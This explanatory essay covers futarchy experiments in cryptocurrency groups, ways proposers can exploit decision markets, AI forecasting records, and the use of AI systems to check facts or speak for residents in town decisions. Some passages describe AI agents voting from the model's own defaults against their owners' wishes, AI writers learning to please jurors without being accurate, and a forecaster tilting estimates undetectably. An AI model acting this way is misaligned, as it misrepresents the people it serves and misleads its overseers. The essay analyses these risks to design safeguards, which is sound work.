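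This can happen only if the traders have information that isn't in the prices when the town decides. If the prices already reflect everything the traders know about the economy, they learn nothing new from the approval. Hanson's advice to measure prices over a short, announced period, and to pay more for information just beforehand, should therefore help. Nobody seems to know how much private information usually remains, and Hanson hopes to run laboratory experiments because theory is limited.

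The two sides are partly arguing about different claims. In the comments on their own post, Dynomight asked Hanson which assumptions would make market prices equal the causal effects of a decision. Hanson answered that prices settle on whichever conditional estimate is most profitable, and that decisions should use that estimate. Another commenter suggested that the bias inflates only the prices of options that are unlikely to win, because buyers can no longer count on a refund once an option starts to look like the winner. But in the second coin game, B stays overpriced even when it is about to win. Hanson has shown that careful timing can remove the bias in the coin games, but it is less clear that a town could control when shopkeepers, councillors and developers get their information.

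### What happened when groups tried it?

The main trials of futarchy have been in cryptocurrency, where many groups manage shared funds through software and give votes to holders of a digital token. These groups are called DAOs, short for decentralised autonomous organisations. MetaDAO is the best-known futarchy platform among them.

Bankless' *the beauty of futarchy* explains how markets can choose a policy. Traders deposit money and buy or sell the group's token in two markets, one for the case where a proposal passes and one for the case where it fails. If the "pass" price averages at least 3% more than the "fail" price over the trading period, the software carries out the proposal. MetaDAO's traders once approved a proposal to destroy some of its tokens, against the team's wishes, and a spin-off fund, mtnCapital, used a market to decide to close and refund its holders.

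Sanctum, another group on the platform, attracted 1,648 participants over four proposals, according to Galaxy's *The State of Onchain Futarchy*. That was more than two much larger DAOs had in all of 2024, though some people may have joined hoping for free tokens. Participation elsewhere was low. The approach has since grown, and in October 2026 Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom* reported that decision markets governed $50.5 million across 22 DAOs. These figures measure adoption, not whether the method leads to good decisions.

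Optimism, which runs a network of linked blockchains, made a more direct comparison in 2025. Traders and the organisation's usual Grants Council each chose five projects from the same 22. Each chosen project would get 100,000 of Optimism's tokens. The measure was the rise over 84 days in "total value locked", the dollar value of deposits in a project on those blockchains. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports that 430 people made 5,898 trades with play money, after the organisers removed 4,122 suspected bots.

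Two projects appeared on both lists. The traders' other picks did better than the council's, by about $32.5 million overall, mostly because of one project that the council had ranked sixth, one point short of its top five. The traders picked the two best performers but also the worst. They also greatly overestimated the gains, forecasting about $239 million for their five projects when the actual total was about $31 million. Their favourite, Rocket Pool, was forecast to gain $59 million but gained nothing, apparently because people were confused about which deposits would count.

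The council's side objected that it had received little more than a list of names and had left some of its votes blank. It thought a random selection would have been a better comparison. The organisers replied that the council had been free to run its usual application process. Play money may also explain some of the overconfidence, because nobody lost anything by guessing high.

A more basic problem was that Optimism asked traders only how much each project would grow if it received a grant, and gave grants to the five with the highest forecasts. Hanson's rule compares that forecast with one for the same project without a grant. Leaving out the comparison favours projects that would grow anyway. Optimism's follow-up, the *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis*, is consistent with this. The grants no longer had a statistically significant effect once the analysis accounted for the projects' earlier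 growth.

In July 2025, the Uniswap Foundation used a betting market to decide which of four lending projects would receive $100,000. *Case Study* (Geer, 2025) explains that traders forecast each project's deposits with and without the money, and the project with the largest difference won. Over five days, 29 people traded more than $70,000. The winner, Morpho, ended up with deposits of $207 million, 11.8% above the forecast. This result tests only the forecast with the grant. Nobody can observe what Morpho's deposits would have been without it, so we don't know whether the grant made the difference traders predicted.

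Geer also reports that insiders had more influence than expected, and that the foundation wants to reduce this influence. Hanson's first remedy for decision selection bias was to let insiders trade. Their information makes the price more accurate, but a small market they dominate will look unfair to everyone else, and they may have their own reasons to want a project to win.

A smaller experiment by Kleros, a project that settles disputes using blockchains, shows how easily selection effects can arise. Traders estimated how its co-founder Clément Lesaege would rate various films. *What the First Foresight Experiment Taught Us About Predicting Clément's Movie Taste* reports that his rating came closest to the market's estimate for the film he had picked himself. Kleros notes that he is more likely to watch films he expects to enjoy, which helps explain why the estimates for the others were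 off. For the next round, Kleros asked him to choose all the candidates.

### Who checks the proposals?

People who want money from a group can also design their proposals to exploit the rule. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a 2026 post on an Ethereum research forum, describes five ways to do this under a rule that passes a proposal if the token's "pass" price is at least 2% above its "fail" price.

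In one example, someone asks for $600,000 to run an advertising campaign before anyone knows whether a major exchange will take part. There is a 20% chance that it will, which would make the campaign worth $1.2 million to the token's holders. Otherwise the campaign is worth $100,000. On average, the group would lose $280,000 by funding it. But traders expect to learn about the exchange before the market closes, and they expect the campaign to pass mainly if the news is good, so they price the "pass" token mainly for that case. This is the same problem as with coin B, and it also gives people a reason to leave a proposal's most important detail unsettled.

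Another method is to threaten the group. A company that supplies trading funds asks for a $500,000 renewal worth only $100,000 to the group, and says it will withdraw its services if the proposal fails. The overpayment lowers the fair "pass" price from $1 to 99 cents, but the threat lowers the "fail" price to 96.5 cents, so the proposal passes. The prices are correct given the threat. The group would do better if everybody knew it never gave in to threats, but the rule only compares what happens if this proposal passes with what happens if it fails.

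A proposer can also promise useful work and buy enough "pass" tokens to win, whether or not the work will happen. If propping up the price costs $120,000 and the work would cost $180,000, the proposer spends less by propping up the price, collecting a $300,000 payment and doing nothing, provided the contract lets them keep the money without doing the work.

The post recommends contracts that enforce delivery, ways for outsiders to bet against a proposal, and some random decisions. It also recommends that reviewers reject vague, incomplete or threatening proposals before trading starts. Those reviewers could approve their own bad proposals and block other people's, which is the kind of power that futarchy's supporters in cryptocurrency hoped to remove. The post's author knows of no other defence that covers all five attacks, but doesn't rule one out.

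One reader replied that the problem may be more theoretical than practical, because approving one greedy proposal would make traders expect more of them and cut the token's price by far more than the amount taken. The reader cited someone who asked Kleros for an overpaid job worth perhaps 1% or 2% of the token's value, and said that approving it would have justified a 5–10% discount. The author answered that each new proposal faces the same test, so approving one needn't make the next more likely to pass. The attacks in the post are all invented, and the reader had only one case, so neither side has much evidence about how often the problem occurs.

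If the gatekeepers are necessary, futarchy needs more than voters to set values and traders to predict outcomes. Someone must also decide whether a company that says it will leave is making a threat or giving honest notice, and the answer depends partly on what the company owes the group.

### Is a token's price a neutral goal?

Most of these groups have never voted on a welfare measure and instead use the price of their own token. Alea Research observes that MetaDAO's protocol covers only the "bet on beliefs" half of Hanson's slogan. Optimism came closer to the full idea because its measure followed from a goal it had set for that season.

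There is a good case for using the token's price. People usually buy a token hoping that it will rise, and those who dislike a group's direction can sell. In Hanson's example for companies, which uses the stock price, a charter would require the board to dismiss the chief executive if the shares were clearly worth more without them. A price is also public, hard to dispute, and available without a three-year wait for a council to publish it.

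But choosing the token price as the goal is still a value judgment. It weights people by how many tokens they own, so someone with 10,000 counts a hundred times as much as someone with 100. A user who owns none counts only to the extent that losing them would lower the price. The team that opposed destroying MetaDAO's tokens may have had a different view of what the organisation was for, but the rule didn't take that view into account.

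A group of investors may all have agreed to this when they joined, but people live in a town for many reasons and can't easily sell up. The town's nearest equivalent to a token price would be property values. If the council adopted those as its measure, closing the main street would benefit homeowners near the quieter street and raise the town's score. Tenants in the same buildings might face higher rents, which the measure would count as an improvement.

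## Should an AI judge the facts or speak for people's values?

A town that doesn't want to run a betting market about its main street could ask an AI system for the forecast instead. It could also ask AI systems to speak for residents who have no time to take part, which is a very different job. A forecast of shop takings can turn out to be right or wrong, but an AI that speaks for the baker can only be judged by how well it represents the baker.

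### How good are AI forecasters?

In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest open to people and machines. No AI had won it before, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). De Neufville had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he thinks they are close. He works with an AI forecasting company, but anyone can check the contest's public rankings.

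Metaculus also compares a team of its ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals, where zero would be a tie.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
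| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer result is a statistical tie. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. The result applies only to the best systems, since a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. A council that bought a forecasting system without checking its record could get much worse forecasts than the headlines suggest.

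Results on ForecastBench, a separate test, are similar. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from "superforecasters", people with an unusually good forecasting record. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives the typical superforecaster's score as 68.9 and the best AI system's as 68.8. Ordinary people average 62.8, and language models with no special tuning score just over 61.

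Harford explains that always answering "50%" scores 50, and that perfect foresight scores 100. His examples fit the formula

$$S=100\left(1-\sqrt{B}\right)$$

where *B* is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. By this formula, somebody who always gives the likelier outcome an 89% chance, and is right 89% of the time, scores about 68.9. For the ordinary person's 62.8, the figure is about 83%. The best AI systems are therefore noticeably better than most residents would be, and still wrong fairly often.

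The comparison has weaknesses. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to adjust statistically for the difficulty of newer questions. It planned to collect more predictions in autumn 2026. Some of the questions come from prediction markets, and the forecasters are given the current market price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that none of the forecasters with enough results to test had beaten that price, after correcting for the number of tests. Matching a good price is still useful, but no prediction market covers traffic on Mill Lane, so an AI system would have to forecast it without a market price.

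### Can they check claims too?

A forecast is a good test of judgment because nobody knows the answer when it is made. Harford points out that experts and language models are both good at producing plausible justifications, and that forecasts give us another way to judge them. Fact-checks are harder to grade because somebody has to establish the right answer independently.

The studies of AI note writers on X, for example, measured how people rated the notes but not whether the notes were true. Many popular claims on X also have good published sources that an AI writer can use, while claims about a town may not. If the neighbouring town's takings are in an unpublished spreadsheet and the rumour is on forty websites, an AI system that searches the web will mostly find the rumour.

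A town could test this by taking fifty claims about local matters that its staff can verify from their own files, altering half to make them false, and giving all fifty to the AI without the files. The most useful result would be how often the AI answers that it can't tell whether a claim is true.

### Questions that never get an answer

The town wants to know whether closing the street would raise shop takings compared with leaving it open, but it will see the result of only one of those choices. In April it can find out whether takings rose from last March to next March, but not what they would have been under the other choice.

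The writer Scott Alexander reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that, about a year earlier, the institute behind ForecastBench tested AI systems on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else does. The systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters, though a proper measurement was some months away.

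Even an accurate conditional forecast can give the wrong advice. In the earlier futarchy example, Christmas lights seemed to raise a town's welfare score only because towns bought them mostly when the economy was doing well. An AI forecaster could avoid this by forecasting each case separately:

| | Good economy | Bad economy | Average, if equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| With lights | 78 | 38 | 58 |
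| Without lights | 80 | 40 | 60 |

The lights now correctly lower the score by two. In general, if *z* stands for the background conditions and *W* for the welfare score, the forecaster calculates

$$\text{effect}=\sum_z P(z)\,\big(E[W\mid \text{act},z]-E[W\mid \text{don't},z]\big)$$

so that both options face the same mixture of good and bad times. Ten yes-or-no background conditions make 1,024 combinations. As Alexander says, it would be crazy to ask people for that many forecasts, but an AI system could produce them cheaply. This would be a real advantage over betting markets.

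But the calculation is only as accurate as the list of conditions. If the AI leaves out the department store that is coming to town, its forecast for closure will be too optimistic. Alexander knows of a company that tries something like this but knows of no study of how well it works. To get around the missing answers, researchers at the institute are using *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. This should show whether AI systems can tell causes from coincidences in a game, which is limited evidence of whether they can do so in towns.

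An AI system released this year can't have a ten-year record on long-range questions. Good forecasters can also be badly wrong about a whole subject. Alexander reports that in summer 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year, but AI had solved one by November.

### What if every town asks the same AI?

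Suppose a hundred towns must each judge whether closing a street harms the shops, and each town's adjudicator has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the towns use a hundred independent panels, about ten will get it wrong, and the different answers from the other ninety will give them a reason to look again. If they all use one AI model, there is a 10% chance that all hundred will be wrong. The average number of mistakes is the same, but when the model is wrong, no town can discover the mistake by comparing its answer with a neighbour's.

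Political slant is one kind of mistake that towns could share. Companies and outsiders measure it differently. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic gave models pairs of requests from opposing political sides and had a Claude model grade whether they handled both equally well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so for 94% of the pairs, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for 97% and Meta's Llama 4 for 66%. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked about 10,000 Americans to judge 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. Both Democrats and Republicans thought that nearly all the models leaned left on 18 of the questions.

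These results come from models that newer ones have since replaced, and they don't contradict each other. A model can be equally polite and thorough with both sides and still give answers that most readers consider left-leaning. Readers may also see slant in an accurate answer. Neither method tests whether the system picks its facts fairly, which is what a town most needs to know. To check this, a council could ask the system for the five most important facts for closure and the five most important against, and have supporters and opponents look for omissions in both lists.

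Whoever configures the system can also influence the answer. In tests of *Habermolt*, the platform for AI representatives, researchers had a model write group statements from the same opinions under different instructions. Asking it to be specific raised the score for concrete detail from 1.8 to 3.9 out of 5 with one AI judge, and from 1.4 to 2.9 with another. According to one judge, the representatives also stopped recognising the statement as theirs, but the other judge disagreed. If a council officer writes "focus on the economic effects" in the instructions, residents may never find out why the report hardly mentions the walk to school.

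Another reason Harford worries about who controls accurate forecasts is that predictions can shape the future as well as describe it. If an AI system that everybody trusts forecasts that half the shops will close, landlords may stop investing and banks may stop lending, which would make the shops close and the forecast count as a success.

### Would people take part?

In *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, the study mentioned earlier, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) asked 1,850 Germans how they felt about AI running parts of a deliberation, such as summarising contributions, checking facts and choosing participants. Each person read descriptions of six tasks chosen at random from twelve, three done by AI and three by humans.

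| | Human does the task | AI does the task |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to take part | 47.4% | 40.0% |
| Expect a good-quality deliberation | 56.9% | 47.5% |

Telling people that AI would do a task therefore reduced the number of willing people by about a sixth. Of the 761 people who had no interest in at least one AI-run version, 45% gave distrust or fear of AI as a reason, and 13% said they preferred dealing with people.

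Income and education made no clear difference to people's willingness to take part. The gap depended on what they thought of AI, and it largely disappeared among people who saw large benefits and small risks. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this a new "deliberative divide". A town that replaced its facilitators with AI might still get a good mixture of rich and poor, but it would hear less from people who distrust AI, which would be a particular problem if the consultation was about AI.

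The results seem to conflict with the Habermas Machine experiments, where participants preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's. However, those participants had already agreed to take part and were judging statements they could read, while the German respondents were imagining a process that most of them had never tried. Trying it might make them more comfortable with it, but people decide whether to take part before they have tried it. Attitudes may also have changed since the survey in February 2025.

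In an earlier version of the article, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch noted that respondents rated AI fact-checking about the same as human fact-checking, but were warier of AI that summarises and organises arguments. Experts tend to see those two tasks as AI's most promising. The public's preference makes some sense, because a bad summary misrepresents the people whose arguments it covers. The preference could also mean that people will accept an AI's fact-check without asking how good it is.

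### Sending an AI in your place

The Habermas Machine needs people to write, read and rank, and a busy resident may not do any of that. On Habermolt, an AI agent does it for them:

1. The agent interviews its user and keeps notes on what they think.
2. At intervals the user chooses, it looks for open discussions and joins those where it judges that its notes are good enough.
3. It writes an opinion for the user, ranks the proposed group statements, and can propose one of its own.
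4. The platform combines the rankings by the Schulze method and updates the winner whenever anybody joins or changes something.
5. A weekly email shows the user the action that another model thinks is most likely to misrepresent them.

Users can correct anything at any time. When the researchers wrote up their findings in May 2026, 159 agents had produced 2,404 opinions in 140 discussions.

The agents' opinions were suspiciously alike. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes had an average similarity of 0.745, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.649 for opinions that followed an interview on the topic. The second figure is rough because it comes from only 33 opinions. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Longer notes didn't make opinions more distinctive, and agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as similar.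 The researchers suspect that the opinions reflected the models' own views on a topic, but they can't show this from these data.

It matters a great deal whether this is true. Suppose 45% of residents want the street closed, and the agents vote for everybody.

| How agents go wrong | Votes to close | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each has a 15% chance of voting the wrong way, independently | 0.45 × 0.85 + 0.55 × 0.15 = 46.5% | Stays open, correctly |
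| A fifth know too little and fall back on the model's default, which is to close | 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 = 56% | Closes, wrongly |

In the first case, most of the mistakes cancel out. In the second, fewer than one agent in eight votes against its owner's wishes, but those mistakes all go in the same direction.

Users are supposed to catch such mistakes, but of the 91 people whose opinions came through an agent on the platform, only eight had ever revised one. It seems more likely that many of the other 83 never looked than that they were all satisfied. Corrections apply only to the agent's future contributions, so if an agent has misunderstood the baker in twelve discussions, the baker has to fix twelve opinions by hand. The platform also can't tell whether someone who edits an opinion is correcting the agent's mistake or has changed their mind.

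Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed in 2026 that personal agents vote on their owners' behalf. An agent would infer its owner's preferences from what they have written and said, and ask them when it was unsure about something important. This would help with the problem in the second row of the table if agents can detect their own uncertainty. Habermolt's agents also had to judge whether they had enough information before joining a discussion, and their opinions were still similar.

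### How can twelve people check a million answers?

In *AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel* (2025), Buterin had suggested a different division of labour. People supply a small number of careful judgments, and competing AI systems do the rest. In a town it might work like this:

1. Anybody can enter an AI system, which must answer every question in advance.
2. The town draws a small random sample of the questions.
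3. A human jury answers those, with plenty of time and help.
4. The town scores each system by how close it came to the jury, and uses the best one's answers to all the other questions.

Because nobody knows which questions the jury will get, a system's best strategy is to answer all of them as the jury would.

The questions can be about values. Suppose each system gives a weight to every concern that residents raised, and the jury compares a few pairs. The jury decides that the walk to school matters twice as much as parking, and that quiet on Mill Lane matters as much as the walk to school. One way to score a system is to add up its squared errors, using logarithms so that doubling a ratio counts as much as halving it:

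$$\text{error}=\sum_{(i,j)}\left(\ln\frac{w_i}{w_j}-\ln r_{ij}\right)^2$$

Here *w* is the weight the system gave to each concern, and *r* is the jury's ratio for that pair.

| | School walk ÷ parking | Quiet ÷ school walk | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jury | 2 | 1 | |
| System A | 1.8 | 0.67 | 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.17 |
| System B | 0.5 | 0.33 | 1.92 + 1.21 = 3.13 |

System A wins, and the town uses its weights for the hundreds of concerns that the jury never discussed.

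The sample can be small. Suppose two systems, A and B, sort remarks into factual and value claims and classify 20% of them differently. The jury would side with A on 15% of all the remarks and with B on 5%. In a random sample of 100 remarks, A will lead by ten on average, with a standard error of about 4.4. A will therefore nearly always come out ahead, whether there are 4,000 remarks in total or a million.

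Rare mistakes are harder to find. If a system misreads 2% of the remarks, and the misread remarks all come from Mill Lane, a sample of 100 has a 13% chance of including none of them. The town should therefore take extra samples from small groups that have a lot to lose.

The method also treats the jury's judgment as correct. That is reasonable for sorting remarks, but a traffic counter measures traffic more accurately than any jury can estimate it. On questions of value, a jury of twelve drivers will select the system whose answers best match drivers' values. Choosing jurors at random helps, although twelve people are still a small sample of a town. Systems might also learn to produce answers that jurors like, just as AI note writers could learn to sound helpful without being accurate.

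### Should AI handle the facts while people keep the values?

A popular compromise is to let AI advise on facts and leave values to people, and there is a good case for it. AI systems have a record on factual questions that anyone can inspect, but no equivalent record could show that an AI is right about how much the carer ought to mind. A traffic counter can expose an AI's error about traffic, while only the carer can expose an error about the carer's priorities, and the experience with Habermolt suggests that the carer probably won't. The German survey suggests that people would accept this division more readily than AI summaries of their arguments.

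The main objection is that controlling the facts can be enough to control the decision. For example, if a hundred residents will vote to close a street as long as they think this is likely enough to make it lively, whoever estimates that likelihood can determine the vote.

| Chance of a lively street that they require | Residents |
|---|---|
| 50% | 40 |
| 65% | 15 |
| 80% | 45 |

If the AI reports a 70% chance, 55 people vote to close, but only 40 do if it reports 60%. That ten-point difference reverses the result even though nobody's values have changed and nobody has interfered with the vote. An honest forecaster could easily be off by that much, and a dishonest one could change the estimate without anybody being able to prove it, since a single outcome can't show whether 60% or 70% was right.

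This is a serious objection, but it also applies to traffic engineers. Towns have long depended on people who could tilt a decision by rounding a number up, and they have managed that risk by letting others check the work. The risk is greater with AI because one company's system might tilt the figures in a hundred towns and, unlike an engineer, it doesn't have to face residents at the meeting.

The other objection is that people work out what they value partly by arguing and by hearing from people they had never considered. In the Manchester poll, people became less willing to risk convicting the innocent after experts asked them to imagine being wrongly accused. An agent that votes from notes its owner wrote a year ago can't have that experience for them. Habermolt's researchers acknowledge that their platform hands most of this process to the agents, and they leave open whether reading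 the results still changes people's minds.

The same objection applies to the factual half of the compromise. Harford compares asking an AI for a forecast to asking it for an essay, because either way you miss out on the thinking. He cites work by Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes, who found that forecasting tournaments tend to make participants less politically polarised. A resident who has to estimate how many cars would move to Mill Lane must picture the street, and may start to care about it. The mediator could keep some of this benefit by asking residents for their own estimates before showing them the AI's.

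So the compromise is better than letting AI do both jobs, but AI still influences people's values, mostly through the choice of facts, which the town can at least inspect.

### Which safeguards work?

| Safeguard | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Asking several models | Mistakes peculiar to one model | Mistakes that they share |
| Publishing sources | Evidence that the AI invented or misread | Evidence that it left out |
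| Appeal to a human panel | Mistakes that somebody notices and contests | Mistakes that nobody notices |
| Stating uncertainty | False precision | A range that is itself wrong |

Adding more models doesn't always improve the answer. In Metaculus's summer comparison, teams of 30 or more bots did worse than the best ten, presumably because the extra bots were weaker. A town would do better with a few models that have good records and come from different companies. Disagreement among them is a useful warning, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent people, because the models learned from much of the same text.

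Published sources help most when somebody has a reason to read them. The accountant who knows the neighbouring town's figures will notice if the sources leave them out. Other residents will probably see a long list of links and feel reassured.

An appeal panel relies on people to complain, and most people, like Habermolt's users, don't. The town should therefore combine appeals with a random check like Buterin's jury, which finds mistakes whether or not anybody has objected.

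An AI system's stated probabilities are useful only if they match how often events actually happen, and a town can check that with short-term local questions. If the system gives an 80% chance to each of fifty unrelated events, about forty should happen, and anywhere from 34 to 46 would be unsurprising. If only 25 happen, the council should stop relying on the system's percentages and would have good reason not to ask it about the effects of closing the street. A good result wouldn't prove that the system is right about those effects, for the reasons given earlier.

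The council can also use the range to decide what the panel should look at first. If the AI estimates the chance of a lively street at 60% to 70%, the vote in the example could go either way, and the panel should examine that forecast before anybody votes. If the range is 66% to 78%, the vote would close the street anywhere in that range, and the panel would do better to check whether the range is too narrow.
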